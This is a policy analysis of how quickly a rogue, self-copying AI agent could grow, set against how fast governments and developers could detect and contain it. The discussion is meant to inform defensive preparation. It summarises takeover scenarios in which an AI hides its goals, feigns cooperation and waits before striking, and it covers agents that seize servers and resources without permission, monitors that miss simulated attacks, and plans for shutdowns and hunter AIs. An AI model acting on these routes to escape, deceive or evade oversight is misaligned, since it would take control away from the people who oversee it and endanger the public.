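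The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out Air's and Guan's experiments. The newer results are considerably stronger on copying alone, but the reviewers' main complaint still applies. No study they examined came close to real conditions, and the newer experiments also used targets that researchers had built to be vulnerable. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test, since that would mean releasing a self-replicating agent onto the internet.

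### Chips, income and production

Researchers have measured the speed of only two things a growing agent needs to do, copying software and spreading from machine to machine, and both measurements come from laboratories. Neither experiment measured how quickly an agent could find and capture AI chips in the outside world.

A rogue agent could also earn money and rent processors. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for an AI system to support itself indefinitely. Its expected income must at least cover its running costs, and it must start new copies faster than people shut them down. They argue that the necessary tools already exist. For example, an agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account and use it to pay some computing services, which would avoid some of the identity checks that stopped earlier models.

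There is little evidence that an agent could earn enough. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects on which even leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard in 2025, though newer models would probably do better. They also cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Air and colleagues put the rent of an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week, so the agent's earnings would have rented roughly one chip.

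An agent that found profitable work would also face competition. If it can do a job cheaply on rented processors, companies can do the same job with AI services on processors they already have, and the price of that work will fall. Stealing money avoids that problem but gives the victims a reason to look for the agent.

No AI system has shown how fast it could expand physical production. In the war economies, new plants usually took well over a year to deliver anything, even when a government paid for them. An agent might avoid most of that delay by using existing factories and laboratories, but it would then depend on the people who run them.

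How much this matters depends on the kind of irreversible harm. An agent that shut down hospital computers or a power grid could kill people within days without owning a factory. Those deaths would be irreversible, but the survivors could still mobilize and remove the agent. Taking permanent control would be much harder. Processors fail and power stations need fuel and repairs, so an agent that killed or disabled most people would soon stop running unless it had machines to take over their work. In the race model, K (the size the agent must reach) could therefore be small for a serious disaster but enormous for a takeover.

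### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. He reasons that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using a forecast in which human-level AI arrives around 2036, he estimates that whoever trained such a system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

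Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would work together against people, and discusses elsewhere why they might. He expects people to make most of the copies, because AI labour is profitable. In his scenario, the copies would mostly behave well while companies gave them more responsibilities, and would turn on people only when they saw a good chance of winning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that an AI would need such a large population. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the book's online supplement, they reply that one AI could be far more capable than any human, so counting copies as if they were people may mislead. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. If numbers did matter, they therefore expect little time to pass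 between the arrival of an AI that could take over with a million copies and the day a million copies are running. The AI could also start with humanity's factories and computers and build its own later.

By these arguments, a model that its developer has already deployed would start the race with more than one stolen server. If all its copies turned hostile together, it might have very few doublings left to make. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the attacking group doubled about every 17 hours by recruiting agents that were already running. As a rough guide, 700 agents growing at that pace would become 200,000 in about six days.

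But those agents had found a shared message board. Copies that serve separate customers usually have no way to reach each other, and a developer can keep it that way. The developer also owns or rents the machines and can switch them off, although OpenAI needed more than a week to find and stop every version of the model involved in July. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way around this. They might use persuasion or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be working normally. Each plan works only if particular people cooperate or fail to notice it for a long time. That may well be possible, but it would take much longer than copying a file.

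A larger population would also be better at breaking into new machines, though with diminishing returns. Crawley and Tanaka model hacking as a search through possible sequences of actions, in which each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore. Each doubling of the agents' useful work raises their chance of success by roughly a fixed number of percentage points at first, and by less as it approaches certainty. But the model assumes that each success adds new agents in proportion to the existing population. The expected number of new agents therefore grows faster than the population, so a large group can grow rapidly where a small one would die out. These results depend on the model's assumptions, which may not hold for a real population.

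Drexler counts the world's other AI systems among the latent resources people could use against a rogue agent. The most serious difficulty Karnofsky raises is that many of those systems might be copies of the agent or share its aims, in which case mobilizing them would help the agent. Drexler's answer would be to use varied systems for bounded tasks and have them check one another. But defenders who rely on one company's model for most of their computing work have fewer usable resources than one would expect from the number of processors.

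### Growing before the defenders' clock starts

In Nick Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret before it acts openly. It makes a long-term plan and gathers the means to carry it out while hiding its goals, perhaps by pretending to cooperate with its developers. It stops hiding only when it is strong enough that secrecy no longer matters.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an ageless AI could regard decades as a short time and would have good reason to avoid an early fight. It would make itself useful and build trust while people came to depend on it for power, finance, security and even government decisions. By the time it moved against them, they would have little ability left to resist.

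Either plan lets the agent grow before the response time D starts to run, and it might make nine of its ten doublings before anyone looked for it. In Yampolskiy's scenario, people would also have lowered K themselves by handing over their power grids and security systems. They would respond more slowly too, because shutting the agent down would cut off services they needed. In Knorr's terms, the country would keep its economic capacity but lose much of its will and administrative competence.

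Growth leaves traces, however, and Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual processor use, new model servers and network scanning. A file as large as a Qwen model is hard to move unnoticed across most company networks, but such transfers are routine in an AI company. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 estimate that companies typically take 10 days to detect an intruder. An agent that doubled weekly would be less than three times its original size after 10 days. The earliest breach in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, long enough for the same agent to grow to 4,000 times its original size. But that breach was small and didn't spread, which probably helped it go unnoticed.

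Waiting is also risky for the agent. If people had a 2 per cent chance each month of discovering it, it would have only about a 9 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 1 per cent a month, its chance would be about 30 per cent. These figures assume that the agent is doing something people could discover. But Yampolskiy's agent might spend most of its time doing the work its customers had asked for, and no monitoring system would detect anything wrong with that.

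A patient agent would also risk being replaced by its developer before it acted. Within nine months, Anthropic released all three Claude Opus models that Air and colleagues tested. A model due to be replaced next year can wait for decades only if it copies itself somewhere safe, which exposes it, or passes its aims on to its successors, which might not share them. Meanwhile, other developers would be building systems at least as capable, which defenders could use to look for the agent. An agent that expected this might prefer to act early, but it would then have fewer resources and face a better-informed world than if it had waited.

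The case for patience therefore depends heavily on what people do in the meantime. Twenty years would favour the agent if people grew more dependent on one opaque system, but would favour the defenders if people improved monitoring and varied their suppliers. Yampolskiy gives reasons to expect dependence, mainly convenience and efficiency, but people could still keep backups and manual controls.

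### Can people copy the agent's strategy?

Legitimate users of AI already have far more hardware than an escaped agent would. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so an agent with 10,000 would have less than 0.2 per cent of that. Legitimate users can also coordinate large groups of agents. OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, according to Crawley and Tanaka.

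In his September 2019 essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines whether such an advantage would last. He imagines that an unaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with people's, controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. He credits the researcher Jessica Taylor with an argument from symmetry, in which the people are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people would keep about 99 per cent of the total.

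The assumption is that whenever the AI finds a good way to gain long-term influence, a group of people with similar resources can find an equivalent. If the AI invests in faster chips, for example, they can do the same, although they don't have to copy its moves. They also don't need to share its goals, because influence is useful for almost any purpose, including ones they haven't yet chosen.

Much of Christiano's essay is about how the assumption could fail. The failure he considers most important is that people may not know how to build capable AI systems that do what they want. Building a very intelligent AI would then be a good strategy for an AI with the right goals but a terrible one for anybody else. Another is that people are fragile and need food and a habitable environment, so an AI that doesn't care about these things could gain by threatening to release a plague, and people could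 not make an equivalent threat. He also considers that the AI might manipulate people more easily than they could manipulate it, and that AI systems with simple, explicit goals might agree with each other more easily than people do.

The assumption is also of little use for judging the period before a response takes effect. Taylor's 99 groups all compete for influence from the start. In the first weeks of a real attack, most of the groups holding the 99 per cent would be running shops and hospitals, unaware of any contest. People can't copy a strategy they haven't seen, and a hidden agent would reveal as little as possible. If they needed 90 days to notice the strategy and build an equivalent, their advantage would start to have an effect on day 90.

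Some of a rogue agent's best moves would be illegal, so law-abiding defenders couldn't copy them. A cloud company that loses processors to theft can't legally steal replacements from its competitors, though it can usually buy or borrow more. But defenders often don't need to match the agent's growth, because they can take away the resources it already has. Christiano's argument is strongest for a long contest between AI systems that people can trust and a rogue agent that cannot strike a decisive first blow, which is close to Drexler's prepared world.

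### Three agents in the race model

The three cases below use the earlier example, in which defenders find the agent when it has 1,000 of the million processors it needs. The last column shows what changes if the agent stays hidden until it has an eighth of what it needs.

| Agent | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: earns money and rents processors | 11 weeks | 110 weeks | 33 weeks |
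| Middling: breaks into servers but must search for suitable ones | 1 week | 10 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Fast: finds a new server as soon as it finishes each copy | 1 hour | 10 hours | 3 hours |

Only the fast agent's doubling time comes from an experiment, and that experiment supplied the targets. The slow agent's doubling time is an illustration. If it earns 25 per cent more than its rent and saves four weeks' rent before adding a processor, each processor pays for another in 16 weeks. With compounding, the total doubles in about 11 weeks.

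A 90-day response, or about 13 weeks, reaches the slow agent long before it is ready, whether or not it hides at first. An 18-month response, or about 78 weeks, also arrives in time if defenders find the agent at 1,000 processors, but not if the agent has hidden until it needs only three more doublings. The outcome for the slow agent depends mainly on its assumed profit margin. If it only covered its costs, it would never grow. If it earned twice its rent, it would double in less than three weeks, and one that hid at first would be ready before a 90-day response arrived.

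The middling agent could do irreversible harm about three weeks before a 90-day response takes effect, but any response that takes effect within two months would come first. Because the outcome depends on how quickly defenders act, the world's larger resources could help most in this case. OpenAI took about eight days to contain the agents on its package server in June, and in that time this agent would have little more than doubled. But if the response had to wait for a software repair to reach half of the affected machines, which takes about 69 days by the earlier estimate, the harm and the response would come at almost the same time. To stop the agent from growing in the meantime, defenders would have to remove a little over 9 per cent of its processors every day.

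The fast agent would outpace any response that waits for a meeting. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs on their own machines, and in that time this agent would grow about 45-fold. Whether it succeeds depends on how many processors it can capture. A million H100-equivalents is about a sixth of what the five developers were using at the end of 2025, and most of those chips are in data centres run by companies that would notice losing much of their capacity. If the agent could reach only 100,000, it would capture them in about seven hours and then stop growing, so it would succeed only if that number were enough.

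That depends on whether the irreversible step can happen entirely through computers. If the agent also has to make something physical, it needs time for that work on top of the time it spends growing. Suppose the work takes six months and can't begin until the agent has a million processors. A fast agent would then need six months and ten hours, and a 90-day response could stop it with three months to spare, if the responders still had enough working computers and people to act. A 90-day response would again be too late if a superintelligence could finish the work in a few weeks with existing laboratories and machines, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, or if it could pass the work off as an ordinary company's orders before anyone found the agent.

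## What would shorten the delay, and at what cost?

If a rogue agent could do irreversible harm in ten weeks and the response would take thirteen, people would need to make up a little over three weeks. They could notice the agent sooner, decide faster, or keep machines and staff ready. They could also slow the agent down while a larger response got under way. Some of these measures cost little more than analysts' salaries, but the most drastic would cut off electricity or communications that people need to stay alive.

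### Noticing an agent sooner

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of coming attacks. It lists seven warning indicators: scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to obey), deception, manipulating people, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and drifting away from safe behaviour.

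The warning level depends on where people have seen these behaviours. At level 0 nobody has seen any, and at level 1 they have appeared only in research. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, concealment, measurable harm and at least three indicators in a single case. At level 5, controls have failed and corrections no longer work.

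The July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on this scale. The agents took resources without permission, disguised some of their actions and did measurable harm, which fits level 4. But it was one incident, and it began in a test, where level 1 would normally apply. The levels also change too slowly to alert a security team to an attack that began an hour ago. They would probably help more with the decision stage, because a government already at level 3 would have a reason to prepare its plans and contracts.

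Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, ask whether outsiders could find a rogue agent through open-source intelligence, which means investigating with information that anyone can obtain. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, and listed 12 traces that an agent might leave. They give priority to three methods:

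- Analysts would collect conversations with AI systems that users have posted online and look for deceptive or disobedient behaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- They would search internet address and hosting records for a system that was copying itself or making unexpected connections.
- They would compare what a system told its operators with what it had actually done.

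The interviewees were most confident in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that relies on such a model must contact one of these companies at every step of its reasoning. But the copies in Air and colleagues' experiment ran on the captured servers themselves, so an agent like that would send no such traffic.

Bollinger and colleagues say that outsiders could use all three methods without help from AI developers or intelligence agencies. But they rate a self-copying agent as hard to detect unless a regulator can demand companies' data, and they accept that open sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time. Monitoring them might find an agent that grew over many months but would probably miss one that doubled every few hours. They propose an international monitoring body, independent of AI developers, that would combine public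 information with data from cloud companies.

Developers can see much more, but their monitors also miss attacks. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them in every run and caught only 8 in every run, so a single check would on average have caught fewer than half. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that is easier to claim about an attack whose details the company already knows.

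### Finding out what is responsible

Several governments now set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents, which should help investigators connect an attack with the model behind it. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) compare the rules in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. California allows 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

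Such deadlines would have saved little time in July, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face could have sent the server names and accounts it found to every large developer at once, OpenAI might have recognized its own package server days sooner. Bollinger and colleagues propose regular data sharing between infrastructure companies and independent monitors, which would probably help attribution more than a shorter reporting deadline.

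### Deciding in advance

Many reporting rules apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that California's law counts the removal of a model's weights from its developer's control as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. An agent that had copied itself out of a laboratory could make most of its doublings before any such harm occurred.

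Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Officials would work through them in order and then escalate the incident, discard it, or send other countries an alert. Three events would lead to escalation even if nobody had yet been harmed: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leave the developer's control, or the developer loses control of the system. This is based on the WHO rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Officials would also group small incidents that shared a cause and assess them together.

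When Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents, five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The only case they classed as loss of control led to an alert. Their test does not show how quickly governments would act on the result.

Advance authorization removes more of the delay, because somebody has already made the decision. Axios reports that OpenAI gave its responders a new rule after the Hugging Face attack. When an AI monitor raises an alarm about a dangerous agent, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, an alert as ambiguous as the one in June would stop the test.

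An agent that needs ten more doublings would have to double every 3 minutes to finish before a 30-minute response, whereas doubling every 33 minutes would have been fast enough to finish before OpenAI's response on 19 July. OpenAI eventually wants fully autonomous shutdowns for severe cases. But its rule covers only machines that OpenAI controls, and a government would need legal authority to shut down anyone else's machines in the same way.

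Exercises can show officials where that authority is missing. Wasil, Smith and colleagues recommended in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the American government set up an AI emergency unit, write plans for particular scenarios, specify what would activate them and hold regular drills. The Institute for Security and Technology has run two tabletop exercises and found that policymakers knew little about what a loss of control could involve. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described in Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues' *Infinite Potential* (2025), showed how doubts about blame can divide officials. Discussions like these cost little and can expose confusion, but only a drill in which operators actually disconnect machines would show how long that takes.

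Zhang and colleagues report that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for companies that offer generative AI define four levels of severity and cover everything from prevention to recovery. But existing Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and much of the technical work of preparing for a catastrophe remains to be done.

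### Keeping computers and people on call

A government could shorten the redirection stage by paying in advance for resources it can use at once. Under a standby contract, a cloud company or security firm would agree beforehand on the price, the notice period and whose work it would interrupt. The government could also reserve processors that do other work until it needs them. A standby team could work like Israel's reservists, who keep civilian jobs but already know their units and equipment.

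Some governments have such arrangements for other emergencies. The European Union has a Cybersecurity Reserve of private firms under contract to help member countries after large cyberattacks. American airlines have promised aircraft to the military since the early 1950s in return for a share of its peacetime business. The military first called on them in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

The COVID-19 computing consortium also led to a plan for a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve, which a White House committee published in October 2021. Public and private owners would agree in advance to lend machines and experts in a crisis. It is unclear whether the government put the plan into operation, or whether any government has reserved AI processors or a team specifically for a rogue agent. Such a reserve might be secret. Governments could redirect the supercomputers they own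 without asking a company, though many of these machines are poorly suited to running large AI models.

### Containment as a way to buy time

People can also gain time by stopping an agent's growth before they can destroy it. If they froze its growth for a month, a response that would have come three weeks too late would instead come about a week early.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, offers a plan for doing this. He separates incidents from which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which recovery is impossible. Recoverable incidents may be accidental or adversarial. In an accident, for example, many AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, even though none was trying to escape control. In an adversarial incident, an agent deliberately works against its human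 opponents.

He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, like those that halt stock trading after a steep fall or shut down a nuclear reactor when a reading passes a safe limit. They interrupt a dangerous process and allow a quick restart. If a circuit-breaker fails or comes under attack, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversarial agent, officials would instead take graduated measures, each approved by higher authorities, and keep them in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

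The table summarizes his three classes of response.

| Class | Adversarial agent | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little effect on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, steps that need human approval |
| 1: significant restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power, joint international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network divisions, emergency controls on computing |
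| 2: widespread shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in many countries at once, cutting links between their infrastructure |

Officials should choose a class of response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would do. Class 2 could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control and generally would not let it trigger automatically.

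Under this division, the fastest measures apply where no intelligent opponent is trying to defeat them. Seeking approval for each step would be too slow against an adversarial agent that doubled every hour. Responders may also not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher does not settle how they would tell. He accepts that some incidents may move faster than people can decide, and that automatic triggers with very high thresholds may suit some adversarial cases. A minimally disruptive automatic pause on the affected machines, whatever the cause, would give officials time to consider the more disruptive steps.

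Some tools for the mildest class are already on sale. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, that can stop a single agent or a whole company account and block the credentials the agent needs. But an agent running on stolen machines might not depend on those credentials. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Such chips could work against an agent on somebody else's machine, but countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build in the licensing mechanism, and it would have to withstand skilled attempts to defeat it.

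Containment also has to lead to what Gruetzemacher calls threat neutralization, because an agent that survives could start growing again when people restore the network. He imagines an agent that hides parts of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the agent once restrictions ease. Officials would then have accepted the harm of a shutdown that only delayed the agent.

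He therefore wants governments to prepare for their own emergency measures by protecting food, medicine and electricity supplies. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm to be manageable. These preparations might also deter an agent, although one that expected its developer to replace it soon could still take the risk.

### Why the most drastic options are unreliable

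In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examines three ways to fight an agent that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe. He considers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, so he leaves out milder ones such as cutting power to a single data centre.

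The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. This creates an electromagnetic pulse, which induces damaging voltages in electronics and cables. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field strength inside to about a tenth, so the data centres that matter most might survive. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers could mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse would probably also destroy power grids that people needed to defend themselves, while an agent with shielded machines or backups kept running.

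Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but difficult to do. Vermeer considers three methods:

- The large networks that form the internet's backbone could stop announcing routes to one another. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and a capable agent might find other routes.
- Twelve organizations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Shutting down all the root servers would be easier, but stored copies would keep most names working for about a day. An agent could use the numerical addresses directly.
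- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as private links and satellites, so some connections would remain.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the agent. People would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet, while hospitals, banks and utilities struggled to operate.

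Vermeer's last option is specialized defensive AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the agent's machines and use up its processing power, and a "hunter/killer AI" would look for the agent and delete it. Both would have to break into other people's computers, like the beneficial worms that Weaver and Ellis rejected. A strong agent might defeat the vermin. A hunter/killer might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. But defenders could give the hunter/killer whole data centres while the agent searched for processors, which is the best use of latent resources in any of Vermeer's options. He thinks defensive AI is more likely to work than his other two options, but nobody has shown that either design is possible.

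Vermeer concludes that governments should coordinate before a crisis, because countries that already have a joint plan could take many local measures that do less damage. Such coordination is a modest form of Drexler's anticipatory deployment. Vermeer's analysis is weaker evidence about what a well-prepared group of countries could do, because he deliberately left that out.

### More standing capacity or a faster response?

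The agent in the opening example is the middle case from the race model, which starts with 1,000 processors and doubles every week. A standby contract that replaced a month of negotiation would let the response arrive in time. Defenders relying only on greater standing capacity would have to raise the amount the agent needs about eightfold to get the same result.

But a fast decision helps little if nobody is ready to carry it out. Suppose a standing team can switch off about 100 processors a day. If it starts when the agent has 1,000, that is just enough to stop the agent from growing. If it has to wait three weeks for permission, the agent will have 8,000, and stopping its growth would take a team eight times larger, able to switch off about 800 a day.

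Governments should therefore probably spend first on monitoring, advance authorization and a small team on duty, and then on standby contracts for more people and machines. A very large idle reserve makes more sense if the response depends on something that takes years to build, such as new chip factories.

### The objections to being ready

Idle capacity is expensive, and politicians tend to cut it when nothing happens, as several governments did with the research behind the 100 Days Mission. Renting 10,000 older AI chips for a year and leaving them unused would cost roughly $90 million to $175 million, at the $1 to $2 an hour per chip that Air and colleagues give. Researchers could instead use the chips every day, on terms that let the government take them back within minutes. Similarly, if countries have paid for services under the EU's cybersecurity reserve and not needed them, they can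 use them to test their defences.

Brian Jackson of RAND goes further in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), arguing that readiness can pay for itself. He expects damaging AI incidents to become common, in which case a country that adopted AI later but lost less to accidents could gain more overall than one that adopted it first. His scenarios are hypothetical, and his argument supports measures that also help with ordinary failures, such as backups and good monitoring, more strongly than a reserve that is useful only against a rogue agent.

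Automatic triggers can also raise false alarms. Anthropic's search of its test records found six problem runs among 141,006. A monitor that caught all six but raised a false alarm in one run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false alarms, or 96 per cent of all its alarms. A trigger can even make the problem worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7 per cent. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and regulators suspended the rule.

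False alarms matter less if the automatic response is small and easy to reverse. Pausing one training run for half an hour does a developer little harm, even if most alarms are false, whereas a false alarm that shut down a power grid could kill people. But frequent false alarms could lead staff to dismiss real ones, and an agent might trigger some deliberately to bring this about. Drills and regular reviews of the alarm thresholds would reduce this danger but not remove it.

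Governments could abuse the power to shut down computers and networks. During mass protests in January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access for about five days. A law for AI emergencies could let leaders silence opponents by claiming that a rogue agent was at work. Legislators could require evidence from outside the government, court review and an early expiry date, like the 30-day limit on Britain's emergency regulations. An expiry date conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep measures in place until officials have verified that the agent is gone, which could take much longer. Requiring a new vote for each extension would let the measures continue while making the government defend them in public.

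A permanent defensive force might also frighten other countries. A hunter/killer AI that can break into any computer to delete an agent could also break into a rival's military network, and the rival cannot be sure what the AI is for. If the rival responds by building a similar force, it adds to the number of powerful hacking systems that somebody could misuse or lose control of. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience and on avoiding strategic disaster rather than on winning the race to advanced AI. But their strategy includes capabilities to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, which a rival might also find threatening.

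Governments can reduce this problem by choosing defences that are of little use for attack, such as repaired software, backups, manual controls for power stations and shared monitoring. They could also let a hunter/killer AI operate only on networks whose owners had agreed beforehand. That would make it less threatening to other countries, but an agent could escape it by moving to networks whose owners had refused.
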